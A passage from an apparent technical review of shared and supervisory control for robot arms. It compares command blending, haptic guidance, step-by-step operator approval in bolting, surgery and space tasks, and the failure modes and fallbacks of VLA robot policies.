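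*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* presents a remedy that keeps the blending but designs the software's command so that the robot's behaviour meets a formal specification while staying as close as possible to the person's commands. Other remedies replace the average.

### Planning, constraints and reshaped commands

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, treat the operator's command mainly as evidence about the goal. For each possible goal g, the software estimates Q_g(a), the total cost of taking action a now and then finishing the task for that goal. It looks for the action with the lowest expected cost:

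Σ p(g) · Q_g(a)

where p(g) is the current probability of each goal. Suppose a person with a robot arm wants one of three bites of food on a plate. Turning the fork downwards and moving it towards the plate brings all three bites closer, so the software can start at once, before it knows which bite the person wants. If two bites lie on opposite sides of the fork, moving towards one means moving away from the other, and the software waits for a clearer command.

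The software estimates the probability of each goal only from the joystick input. If it also used the robot's own movement, it would move the robot towards a likely goal, count that movement as evidence and become more and more certain. To make the calculation fast enough for 50 updates a second, the researchers assume that the goal will be known for certain at the next step. The software therefore never moves the robot just to find out what the person wants.

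They tested this planner against blending with the distance rule. In the first study, ten people picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the planner and used the joystick less. In the second, 22 able-bodied people used a two-axis joystick to position a fork above a bite of food. The planner gave a higher success rate and shorter times than either blending or direct teleoperation. Blending gave no help 69% of the time because the software had not yet settled on a goal. By the time it had, the person had already done the hard part, turning the fork. Full autonomy was faster still, but the robot chose the bite.

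Fontaine and Nikolaidis report that this planner avoided the collisions that blending caused. That protection depends on the cost function, though, and Javdani and colleagues' cost function counted distance to the target but not obstacles. The search also found that when one bottle stood closely behind another and the operator wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one, even with almost perfect steering. The cost falls as the gripper nears any object, so the estimated probability that the near bottle was the target jumped, and the software's pull towards it cancelled the operator's gentle push. A full push on the joystick would have freed the robot, but the operator would have had to work against the software. Some of Javdani and colleagues' participants met a similar problem when the camera gave the wrong position for a bite and the software kept pulling the fork back to that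 spot.

Genua and colleagues use model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the beginning and plans again. Leaving rotation aside, the plan minimises

Ĥ·‖p − p_human‖² + (1 − Ĥ)·Σ b_i·‖p − g_i‖²

where p is the gripper's position, p_human is the position that the operator commands, g_i is the position of object i and b_i is its probability. Without further conditions, the lowest cost lies at p = Ĥ·p_human + (1 − Ĥ)·Σ b_i·g_i. This is linear blending again, with α = 1 − Ĥ. The difference lies in the constraints: the plan must keep a minimum distance from obstacles and stay within speed limits, and no saving in cost can justify breaking them. In the example of the post, the gripper would stop short or slide around it. A constraint does not tell the software which side the operator prefers, however. The formula also averages the goals. If the probability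 is split evenly between two of six objects, the software has 61% of the control and aims at the empty space midway between them.

Twenty people used the system to pick items from a box. They took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other predictive controllers that set the robot's share of control by distance. The study did not compare the system with direct teleoperation or plain blending, so it is stronger evidence for setting α by entropy than for using constraints to prevent collisions.

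The newest approach passes the operator's command through a generative model. *To the Noise and Back* (2023) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into plausible robot actions. The software adds some noise to the operator's command and the network removes it, which moves the command towards actions like those in the training data. More noise gives the model more influence, much as a higher α would. If demonstrators always passed the post on the left or the right, a command that heads straight for it should be shifted to one side. *FlashBack* (2025) makes the method fast enough for real-time use, and *Assistron* (2026) applies a related method to an existing VLA model. The likely weakness is that the model also alters correct but unusual commands, which an operator needs most when the robot has met something new.

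### Guidance through the operator's hand

Blending changes the command after the operator gives it, so the robot may do something the operator neither asked for nor felt. The software can instead push on the handle and let the robot follow the handle exactly.

Virtual fixtures are software-made guides and barriers of this kind. One type favours a path, as a ruler guides a pencil. Another bars a region, such as the space around a blood vessel. Owan and colleagues use both, and make them weaker when the software is less certain. The guiding force is

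F = −k(q_human − q_robot) − b·q̇_human, with k = k_min + α(k_max − k_min)

where q_human is the position of the operator's hand, q_robot is the position that the software proposes and b is the damping. The stiffness k runs from 10 to 75 N/m. If the hand is 20 mm off the proposed path and holding still, the operator feels a pull of 1.5 newtons when α is 1 and 0.2 newtons when α is 0. The force tells the operator how far to trust the software without another number on the screen.

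In haptic shared control, the software and the operator both apply force to the same handle throughout the task. Designers cap the software's force, often at about 10 newtons, so that the operator can always overpower it. If the operator steers to the left of a post while the software steers to the right, the operator immediately feels the opposing force and can override it by pushing harder.

Boessenkool (2014), in *Haptic Tele-operation Applications*, presents experiments on using guiding forces to help operators maintain fusion reactors. The guidance let people work faster without pressing harder, and it improved their performance much more than better force feedback did. In a simulated peg-in-hole task, guidance along a slightly misplaced path still saved time, but the gain disappeared when the error was larger.

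Force feedback can also help operators who steer groups of robots. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025), 20 people steered teams of simulated drones through a handle that let them feel the forces keeping the drones connected to one another. They finished the task faster with this feedback when they steered one drone and the others followed, but not when they pulled several drones by a virtual anchor point.

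### Guidance compared with taking turns

In *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*, Hofland (2018) at Delft University of Technology compared haptic shared control with traded control when the software is often wrong. Twelve people opened a simulated drawer with a robot arm, using a handle that could push back. They did this with direct teleoperation, with haptic guidance and with traded control, in which the robot opened the drawer by itself while the person watched and could press the space bar to take over for the rest of the trial.

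The guidance and the automatic controller used the same model of the drawer's position. The model was accurate in half of the 24 trials with each and 4 cm off in the other half, enough to make the robot miss the handle or jam. Participants could not tell in advance whether the model would be accurate. The guide's stiffness was 100 N/m, so a person who held the correct course against a wrong guide felt a pull of up to 4 newtons, which is easy to resist.

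| Model of the drawer | Measure (mean) | Direct teleoperation (no model) | Haptic guidance | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Time to open | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| | Peak collision force | 61 N | 65 N | 20 N |
| | Contact with the tabletop | 0.29 s | 0.18 s | 0.01 s |
| 4 cm off | Time to open | 6.7 s | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| | Peak collision force | 61 N | 64 N | 63 N |
| | Contact with the tabletop | 0.29 s | 0.35 s | 1.39 s |

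When the model was wrong, taking turns was clearly slower than guidance. Participants taking turns were slow to notice that the gripper had jammed against the tabletop, and it stayed in contact about four times as long as under guidance. A person already pushing the handle feels a wrong suggestion and corrects it, whereas a person who is only watching has to see the error on a screen that shows depth poorly.

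When the model was right, the automatic controller was no faster than a guided person, but it struck the drawer with less than a third of the force. Hofland had slowed the controller so that people could follow it, and a faster one might also have beaten the guided person's time. Across all trials, the difference in time was not significant.

The experiment probably makes taking turns look better than it would in practice. Participants watched closely because they expected an error in every second trial, and Hofland froze the scene during each takeover and excluded that time from the results. With rarer errors, people would probably watch less carefully and react later. The errors were also easy to correct with guidance, because the model was off in only one direction at a time. Hofland concludes that taking turns suits robots that rarely fail, and guidance suits tasks with frequent small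 errors. The experiment tested only one error rate, so it doesn't show how frequent errors must be before guidance works better.

### Blending with a pretrained policy

SAPS (Shared Autonomy for Policy Steering) applies these ideas to a learned policy. Zhou and colleagues combined the output of π0.5, a pretrained VLA model, with joystick commands without retraining the model. They compared three rules. Equal blending sets α to 0.5 while the operator moves the joystick. Agreement-based blending uses the formula with cos θ. Full takeover sets α to 0, which is traded control with no blending. Under all three, the policy has full control when the operator isn't moving the joystick. The software never blends gripper commands, because a half-closed gripper isn't useful. Instead, the operator's choice temporarily overrides the policy's.

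Fourteen able-bodied people aged 18 to 37 used a gamepad to control a simulated arm, and 13 of them also controlled a real one. The simulated tasks, putting cups on plates and objects in drawers, came from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes familiar tasks so that they fall outside a policy's training. On the real arm, people stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. They made three attempts at each task with each method and did not know which method was active.

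| | Policy alone | Direct teleoperation | Equal blending | Agreement-based blending | Full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Share of time the person steered, real arm | 0% | 100% | 45% | 43% | 44% |
| Share of time the person steered, simulation | 0% | 100% | 47% | 43% | 32% |
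| Workload out of 100, real arm | – | 54 | 39 | 41 | 36 |
| Workload out of 100, simulation | – | 49 | 53 | 31 | 32 |

On the real arm, all three rules clearly beat both the policy and the person working alone. In simulation, only agreement-based blending was significantly better than direct teleoperation. Equal blending did no better than direct teleoperation, and Zhou and colleagues point to a task in which people had to steer against the policy for a long time. Equal blending sets α to 0.5, so two full-speed commands in opposite directions cancel out and the arm stands still.

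The study is good evidence that a person and a failing policy can do more together than either can alone. A policy that succeeds in one of twelve attempts on its own can still grasp and place objects well after someone steers it to the right spot.

The study does not show which rule is best. The rules ranked differently in simulation and on hardware, and the researchers compared each rule with direct teleoperation and the policy, not with the other rules. Full takeover scored highest on the real arm, so the gain there did not depend on blending. The tasks also did not involve the kind of obstacle that makes averaging dangerous.

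The low scores for direct teleoperation partly reflect the time limit. On the real arm, successful attempts took 42 seconds on average and the limit was 50, so some of the failed attempts probably just ran out of time. In the researchers' simulated kitchen test, tripling the limit raised success with direct teleoperation from 47% to 87%. An expert operator needed less help. On ten LIBERO-PRO tasks, the expert succeeded 98.8% of the time with direct teleoperation and between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time with the three rules, but successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with the rules, compared with 46 seconds with direct teleoperation.

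The study also provides little evidence about policies that usually succeed. In the simulated kitchen, π0.5 alone completed 91% of the subtasks, and an expert's help raised this to 95%. Participants steered for 45% of the time, but this understates their workload because they had to watch throughout to know when to step in. Nothing in SAPS alerted them, as a learned alarm might.

### Performance and the feeling of control

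Zhou and colleagues also worked with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms and used large joysticks that he could move with his shoulders. With SAPS, he finished tasks on the real arm 15.5% faster than with direct teleoperation, at the same success rate, and in simulation he was faster and more successful. He still ranked direct teleoperation first in both settings. On the real arm, he also rated direct teleoperation as less work, at 28 out of 100 compared with 37 to 44 for the three rules.

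Javdani and colleagues had seen something similar in their first study. People picked up objects faster with the planner and knew it, but they felt less in control and tended to prefer blending, though not significantly. One participant complained, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". In the feeding study, participants ranked the planner above blending. On average they also ranked direct teleoperation above both blending and full autonomy, even though it was slower, but these differences were not significant either.

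Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such preferences. Several studies that Javdani and colleagues cite found that people prefer whichever system finishes the job faster, even if it leaves them less control. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment with 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some chose to keep control even though they performed worse. The difficulty of the task explains part of the disagreement. Help felt like interference when people picked up a cup with two joysticks, which is easy, but they welcomed more help when positioning a fork with a two-axis joystick, which is tedious. In the SAPS study, none of the 13 people who used the real arm ranked direct teleoperation first, and most found it hard.

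Experience may explain some of the rest. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their expert user, who had no training with SAPS, might come to like it with training, and some of Javdani and colleagues' participants said they came to like the planner over time. Neither study followed people long enough to test this. Someone who depends on a robot arm every day may also want to steer it for its own sake, regardless of any gain in speed.

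More autonomy does not always reduce people's feeling of control. In Genua and colleagues' experiment, the software's average share was 0.68 with their method and 0.23 with one of the others, yet people rated their control almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7. The movements Javdani and colleagues recorded suggest a reason. Some people who liked the planner let it control most of the motion and nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the planner, which was taking a route they would not have chosen.

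## The robot works step by step and the operator approves

In supervisory control, the operator stops steering the robot. The software carries out one step, reports the result and waits for the operator to decide what happens next. Engineers usually write this procedure as a state machine, which is a list of the system's possible states and the events that move it between them. The system is always in exactly one state, so it is always clear who controls the arm.

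To close a valve, a robot might reach for the wheel, grip it, turn it and let go. Each of these steps follows the same pattern.

| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries out a step | The step ends | Operator checks the result |
| Robot carries out a step | The software detects a fault, or the operator presses stop | Robot returns to its last safe state and waits |
| Operator checks the result | Approve | Robot carries out the next step |
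| Operator checks the result | Repeat | Robot carries out the same step again |
| Operator checks the result | Take over | Operator steers by hand |
| Operator steers by hand | The operator finishes the step | Operator checks the result |

A safe state is one that the robot can hold without causing harm while it waits for help. An open gripper 10 cm from the wheel is in a safe state, but a gripper clamped to a half-turned wheel may not be. The checks keep an error in one step from carrying over into the next. For example, if the gripper has missed the wheel, the operator can see this before the wrist starts to twist.

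### A robot that bolts pipes together

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built for places that people cannot easily enter, such as IFMIF-DONES, a planned facility for testing fusion-reactor materials. The robot joins two pipes with a chain clamp, a collar that closes when a single bolt is tightened. The clamp holds the nut, so one arm can do the job. The arm carries a camera, a force sensor and a motorised bolt driver with an eight-sided socket.

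The procedure has six steps:

1. Approach: the robot moves until its camera can see the bolt.
2. Identify the bolt: a vision system estimates where the bolt is and which way it points.
3. Couple: the robot follows a planned, collision-free path and fits the socket over the bolt head.
4. Tighten: the driver turns the bolt until it reaches the required torque.
5. Release: the driver turns back slightly to free the socket.
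6. Withdraw: the robot retreats to a safe position.

After each step, the operator looks at the camera picture, a 3D model of the arm's posture and live plots of force and torque, and then approves the step, repeats it or takes over. The operator can also rehearse a planned path on the 3D model before sending it to the robot.

An admittance controller makes the arm yield to contact in both modes. It takes points along the planned path from a program under automatic control, and follows a stylus moved by the operator under manual control. Switching modes therefore changes only the source of the commands. The stylus pushes back when the socket meets resistance. The controller ignores any commanded position too far from the arm's current one, and if the link fails, it holds the last position it received.

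A second controller turns the driver at a constant speed until the measured torque reaches the target, and it stops early if it receives a stop signal. For the release step, it turns the driver back by a set angle.

A program the researchers call the supervisor ties these parts together. It starts a new step only after the operator has approved the previous one. When the software or the operator detects a fault, the supervisor returns the robot to the last safe state and lets the operator repeat the step or steer by hand. It also puts the robot in a safe state before any change of control.

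Lining up a socket with a bolt takes five degrees of freedom, three for position and two for tilt. The driver adds the sixth by turning the bolt. The arm has all six itself, so it can still turn the bolt if the driver fails.

### Three faults

Pagliara and colleagues tested the system with a misaligned socket, a wrong estimate of the bolt's position and a broken driver.

For the misaligned socket, they ran the coupling step 20 times with the admittance controller and 20 times with a rigid position controller. The admittance controller's compliance cut the mean peak force from 163.3 to 49.7 newtons and the mean contact force from 43.6 to 13.3 newtons. The rigid arm tripped its safety stop in all 20 trials, and someone had to reset it each time, while the compliant arm never tripped it. The trials are strong evidence for compliance but provide little evidence about supervision, because the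 robot followed the same scripted path throughout and the operator had nothing to decide.

To test the operator's part, the researchers shifted the estimated position of the bolt by 42.6 mm and assumed that the operator had wrongly approved the identification step. During the coupling step, the operator saw in the camera image that the socket was heading for the wrong place, stopped the robot, took over and fitted the socket by hand. The test shows that an operator can recover after wrongly approving a step. It does not show how often operators would notice such an error in time, because the researchers planned the interruption.

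For the broken driver, the operator tightened the bolt by moving the arm with the stylus. The arm's joints could not turn far enough in one go, so the operator turned the bolt a little, lifted the socket off, turned it back and fitted it again. This worked in 19 of 20 trials. In the other, the arm hit itself. The operator had not noticed the collision coming, although the 3D model on the screen showed the whole arm. Taking manual control, from stopping the robot to steering it with the stylus, took 3 to 10 seconds. The operator spent part of that time turning the stylus until it pointed the same way as the socket.

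With one failure in 20 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% (the upper 95% confidence bound). One experienced operator, who had trained on the device beforehand, performed all 20 trials, so a newcomer might do worse.

### What the operator still has to do

Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their system. They emulated the vision system, so the robot received the bolt's position instead of finding it. They used a fast local network with about a millisecond of delay, and they note that longer delays would require stabilising methods like those used in space robotics. They also did not expose the hardware to radiation, which matters in a nuclear plant because a step that has worked many times may start to fail as the robot deteriorates. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) makes this point about robots in gloveboxes, which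 are sealed cabinets for handling radioactive material.

The operator is also the main fault detector. The software catches a few basic errors, but the check after tightening relies on the torque reading and the camera picture. A joint can pass both and still leak, and the researchers did not carry out the leak test in the facility's acceptance procedure.

These checks take time. Pagliara and colleagues compare their system with direct teleoperation at the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, where the median time was 163 to 240 seconds per bolt, depending on the operator's experience. About 30% of the working time there went on unplanned actions, mostly because of small misalignments. The researchers argue that their operator would spend this time only on bolts that go wrong, so one person could supervise several robots. If one bolt in ten needed a 200-second rescue, rescues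 would average 20 seconds per bolt. But the operator also approves six steps for every bolt, which would add 30 seconds if each check took 5 seconds. The researchers count no operator time for a bolt that goes to plan, so their estimate is probably too optimistic unless the operator can approve several steps at once.

An operator who sees the socket drifting 2 mm off course during a step has to stop the robot and take over completely, whereas with blended commands they could nudge it back. In *Toward Immersive Teleoperation with Assistive Force Cues to Guide Users*, Manaparampil, Schmidt and colleagues let the operator step in during a movement. The handle pushes the operator's hand gently along the planned path, and if the operator pushes more than 20 degrees away from that direction, the robot switches to direct teleoperation. In a pilot with five people, this took less effort than direct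 teleoperation, but the sample was too small to show whether operators would catch errors sooner.

### Shared and supervisory control when the software makes mistakes

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared shared control with supervisory control. Thirteen people used a remote arm to sort three coloured objects into matching boxes. The task took six actions, three grasps and three placements. Under shared control, the person moved the arm near an object or box, then pressed a button to have the robot make the precise final movement. Under supervisory control, the robot did everything, and the person confirmed or corrected each action. In the first study, the software made no mistakes.

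| Mean result with reliable software | Manual control | Shared control | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sort three objects | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload score | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of time looking at the task | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Supervisory control was fastest and easiest, and 12 of the 13 participants liked it best. These results are close to a best case for the robot, because the researchers had given it the exact positions of the objects and boxes. Under supervisory control, people watched the task for less than half the time, which matters if the software can fail.

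In the second study, the same people faced one, two or three planned errors in every run. The robot either went for the wrong object or box, or made a movement error such as a missed grasp. A person could correct an error only before confirming the action, and a run failed if any error got through. Five of 78 runs failed under shared control and seven of 78 under supervisory control, a difference too small to show that either arrangement is safer. Under each arrangement, people caught most of the 156 planned errors. As in Hofland's drawer experiment, however, they knew to expect errors, which probably made them more careful.

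The gripper had to travel farther to correct errors of choice than errors of movement, and people worked harder. Twelve of the 13 participants said they would rather use the robot's help if it made errors of movement than errors of choice. The frequency of errors mattered less than the researchers had expected. Twelve participants preferred supervisory control when errors were occasional, and five still did when errors were frequent, while another five then preferred to do everything by hand. Most people let the robot carry out at least five of the six actions and took over only to fix a mistake. Some said that shared control kept them more involved and better able to spot errors, and three disliked supervisory control because switching to manual control was tedious.

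These results seem to conflict with Hofland's finding that taking turns was slower than guidance when the software was wrong. The results probably differ because Hofland's participants had to notice the error during a continuous movement, whereas Lin and colleagues' robot needed confirmation before each grasp and placement, so people could catch a wrong choice before it did any harm.

An older experiment suggests that approval helps only if the robot does a good share of the work. Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012), in *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, had 48 people, most of them new to robots, pick up household objects with a remote arm. Each person used one of four methods and had ten minutes for each of three scenes:

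- Steering the gripper directly, people picked up 3.7 objects per scene on average.
- Setting waypoints and approving each one before the robot moved, they picked up 3.1.
- Choosing the final grip and letting the robot plan the path, they picked up 6.2.
- Choosing from grips that the robot suggested, they picked up 6.1.

The waypoint method had an approval step, but people still had to work out a safe path themselves, and they found this method the most boring of the four. The two methods with automatic path planning caused fewer serious collisions than direct steering, although the planner itself caused seven.

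The suggested grips gave no further gain, partly because people misunderstood what the robot had checked. The software coloured a grip green if the arm could reach it without a collision, but did not check whether the object would stay in the gripper. Some people approved green grips without looking closely, and the grasps failed. Others distrusted good suggestions and adjusted them into bad ones. An approval screen should therefore show which checks the software has made and which it has left to the operator.

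### Approving a cut that nobody can undo

The bolting operator checks each step after the robot finishes it. This works because a badly placed socket can be removed. In cancer surgery, a cut into the tumour can spread cancer cells, and the surgeon may not find out until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later. So the surgeon has to approve the cut before the robot makes it.

In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues built a robot that removes kidney tumours this way and tested it on phantoms, which are gel copies of real patients' kidneys. One arm carries a depth camera and an electric cutting needle, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum cup. The software, a state machine with 15 states, scans the visible surface, and a neural network trained on that patient's CT scan estimates where the tumour lies underneath.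 The software then plans one cut and displays it. If the supervisor approves, the robot cuts; if not, it scans again and makes a new plan. After each cut, the robot pulls the tumour back a little further and starts again with a new scan, because the tissue has changed shape.

The robot removed eight tumours with 77 cuts and never cut into a tumour. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, and the vacuum cup lost its grip three times, and a person fixed it by hand each time. These 23 interventions averaged about three per operation. Two operations needed no new plans, and one needed eight.

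The number of approvals was much larger. If each request for a new plan meant one rejected plan, the supervisor judged 97 plans in about 96 minutes of operating time, or one a minute, and rejected about a fifth of them. The main cause of the rejections was stray points from the background of the scan, which made the network's picture of the kidney differ from what the supervisor could see. When the researchers left out a filter that trims stray points from the edge of the scan, the average error in the estimated centre of the tumour rose from 2 to 13 mm, more than the 6 mm margin of healthy tissue that the robot was meant to leave.

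Approval is useful only if the plan is based on current measurements. In a comparison, the robot scanned the kidney once, planned all the later cuts from that scan, and failed in all four attempts. In three it cut into the tumour, and the supervisor stopped the fourth when the needle came too close to the vacuum cup. The tissue had stretched as the cup lifted it, and the robot could not detect this without a new scan.

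The supervisor can also stop the robot during a cut. The needle moves at no more than 2 mm per second, so it takes at least three seconds to cross the 6 mm margin. An attentive person can press stop in that time but probably can't take over by hand, which took 3 to 10 seconds in the bolting trials. An assistant also stands ready to unplug the needle.

One surgeon removed four tumours from the same kinds of phantom, also without cutting into any of the tumours. The surgeon took under four minutes on average, compared with 12 for the robot, and removed less healthy tissue, but cut closer to the tumours. The phantoms did not bleed, so the robot has not yet been tested on one of the main complications of real surgery.

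### How much one approval covers

Some robots already in hospitals need only one approval for a whole procedure. *Surgery 4.0* describes orthopaedic robots that mill bone to fit an implant. The surgeon approves the plan and matches it to the patient's anatomy, then watches while the robot removes the bone. Laser eye surgery works similarly. A single approval makes more sense for bone than for a kidney, since bone keeps its shape while the robot works.

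An operator can also approve a list of steps. In a pilot for *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), people made 14 requests in ordinary language, saying what to remove from an electric-car battery. Language models turned each request into an ordered list of actions and checked the list, and the robots started only after the person had approved it. Getting from request to action took 198 seconds on average, compared with about 300 seconds for planning by hand. The pilot was small and had no control group, so the time saving is uncertain.

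In space, the delay also affects how much each approval should cover. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes two examples. In the SUPVIS Justin experiments, astronauts on the International Space Station chose commands for a humanoid robot on Earth, which planned and carried out each one itself. For NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, planners on Earth used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and checked the plans on a digital copy of the rover before sending them. With a delay of several minutes, a person on Earth cannot approve every small movement.

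An astronaut near the robot can approve smaller steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, tested this with 16 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a rover arm on the Moon. The operator looks at a rock, the software highlights it, and a button press sends the arm to pick it up. The operator then chooses where to put it down in the same way. Requiring a button press prevents the arm from grabbing whatever the operator glances at. With these two approvals, people took 18 seconds per rock, compared with 48 with a joystick. Most of the time saved was in grasping. They also reported a lower workload.

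However, the joystick was better for precise placement. The robot puts the rock down where the operator is looking, and the eye tracker can be wrong by up to one degree, or about 17 mm at a distance of one metre. This probably explains part of the difference. He and colleagues suggest letting the robot handle the grasping while the operator makes the final adjustments by hand. Their simulator also gave the robot the exact positions of the rocks, so the study does not show how often an operator would have to correct it on the Moon.

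The large arms on the International Space Station work in a similar way today. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (2026), they follow set procedures while the crew or ground staff supervise. This works well for structured tasks, but a person generally has to step in when the arm meets a state that the procedure does not cover.

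## Why autonomy fails, and why the fallback is usually a person

A robot arm can fail because it meets a state its procedure does not cover, it misreads a camera image, its grip slips or a motor breaks. The cause largely determines the remedy. A robot that has picked up the wrong tool may need only a clearer instruction, while one with a broken tool needs another way to do the job.

### Kinds of failure

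Several of the examples below come from an audit in *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covered Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, working alone in simulated kitchens.

- Perception: the software gets an object's position or shape wrong. *TiPToP* (2026) describes a robot that models a banana as a simple shape without the hollow of its curve, and errors of this sort lead to collisions.
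- Wrong target: told to turn on the rear-left burner, the robot turned the front-left knob.
- Losing track of the task: told to heat two foods, the robot closed the toaster oven with only the bread inside and left the kebab out.
- Contact and grasping: the robot put a pitcher in a cabinet, but it tipped over after release and fell to the floor.
- Hardware: a motor, sensor or tool breaks, like the bolt driver in the trials by Pagliara and colleagues.
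- Situations outside the training data: Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 55% of the multi-step tasks that appeared in its training data and 33% of those that did not.

The groups overlap, because training gaps usually show up as one of the other kinds of failure, such as a missed grasp on an unfamiliar object. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot may also miss a grasp because it used an old estimate of the object's position, chose an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Anyone who takes over sees the missed grasp before they know its cause.

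For the audit, Shen and colleagues reviewed 193 of 893 failed attempts, using images from three cameras and the simulator's record of how objects moved, and labelled the earliest error that took the robot off course. When they relabelled 45 attempts, their labels matched in 38 of the 44 clear cases. They estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures, lost track of the task in 19%, and failed in physical execution in 53%. Most of the physical failures, 38 of the 53 percentage points, happened on tasks that the policy had managed in other attempts.

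Other counts give different shares. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a VLA model that received its steps from a language-model planner. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorts failed attempts at a stacking task, and *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares π0.5 with TiPToP on the same tasks.

| Robot system and tasks | Failures | Wrong target, or error in planning or tracking the task | Grasping and other physical execution | Other |
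|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, simulated kitchens | 193 | 43% | 53% | 4%, mostly out of time |
| VLA model with planner, simulated kitchens | 81 | 21% | 53% | 26%, driving to a spot the arm can work from |
| VLA model, stacking | 424 | 5% | 63% | 23%, no action attempted; 9%, various |
| TiPToP, its developers' tests | 55 | – | 56% | 35%, perception; 9%, no path found |
| π0.5, comparison with TiPToP | 125 | 99% | 1% | – |
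| TiPToP, comparison with π0.5 | 77 | 91% | 9% | – |

The two rows for TiPToP differ mainly because the comparison included obstacles, several steps and things to remember. The shares therefore depend on the tasks as well as the robot, and an operator should expect a different mix of failures at each site. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), failed grasps were the most common of ten kinds of failure in household tasks. Grasps often failed because the robot first had to move the object to get a clear grip on it.

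Most of these counts also include only the first error that the robot could not recover from. If a robot picks up the wrong cup, for example, the count doesn't show whether it would have dropped the right one. None has a category for hardware failures, which matter a good deal in a nuclear plant.

### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A task with ten steps at 95% each succeeds 60% of the time. Shen and colleagues give the example of a task with 50 steps at 90% each, which succeeds 0.5% of the time.

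Wang and colleagues measured this drop with a VLA model that completed 80% of single tasks, such as opening a drawer. When they chained such skills into 20 longer tasks of 2 to 15 steps, with driving in between, the system completed 19 of 100 attempts. The formula gives about the same result for seven or eight steps at 80%. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because nearly half of the failures were in planning or positioning, which single-skill tests barely involve. For example, the robot reached the right counter but stopped where its arm could not do the next step.

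Fixing one weakness in an autonomous system can expose others. Wang and colleagues gave the planner example videos and a memory of past images, and added software that corrected the robot's position and the gripper's aim. Success rose to 47%, or 49% in new scenes, where the original system managed 18%. Failures caused by poor robot positioning fell from 11 to 1. More attempts then reached the later steps, where the robot dropped objects, put them in the wrong place or knocked things over.

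In the formula, the robot gets one try at each step. If it instead notices every failure and tries once more, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and all ten steps succeed 97.5% of the time. A fallback can therefore help more than a much better policy, provided that the robot notices the failure and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first.

### What a robot can do when it fails

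| Fallback | What it needs | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold | A safe state | The task is urgent, or waiting does harm |
| Retry | A scene that the failure has barely changed | The object has moved, or the cause remains |
| Back up and replan | Room to retreat and fresh measurements | The robot lacks the skill |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A routine prepared in advance | Nobody foresaw the situation |
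| Ask another AI system | Time to wait for an answer | The robot cannot carry out the advice |
| Call a person | A free operator, a working link and a safe state | The person comes too late or misreads the scene |

Stopping leaves the task undone. In a simulator, and on some production lines, the robot can reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when this pays. They set the cost of a reset at ten times the cost of a typical successful attempt. The VLA model OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of its attempts, and each failure ran to the time limit, wasting time worth about 0.23 resets. Even a perfect detector that stopped every failure immediately could save no more than that. A false alarm, on the other hand, costs a reset and a new attempt, about 1.3 resets. The savings therefore cover false alarms on at most

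(13.7 / 86.3) × (0.23 / 1.3) ≈ 2.8%

of the successful attempts. Across the two policies they tested, the limit lay between 2.0% and 3.3%. A cheaper reset would allow more false alarms, but few real sites have one.

Retrying works best when the failure has changed nothing. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarted six robot models from 2,178 situations in which models had failed at simulated tasks. When the robot only had to repeat the failed action, the highest success rate on any group of tasks was 57%. When the failure had moved another object into the way, the highest was 12%, and many were zero. The model OpenVLA-OFT completed 95% to 98% of the same tasks from a normal start but recovered from 16% to 33% of failures.

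Repeated attempts can make matters worse. On one group of tasks, the models' average success fell from 38% before the failure to 5% after it, as they kept pushing the scene further from anything in their training data. Models recovered more often when they looked at the scene again after 4 movements instead of 32, since a robot carrying out a long sequence may be following an outdated plan.

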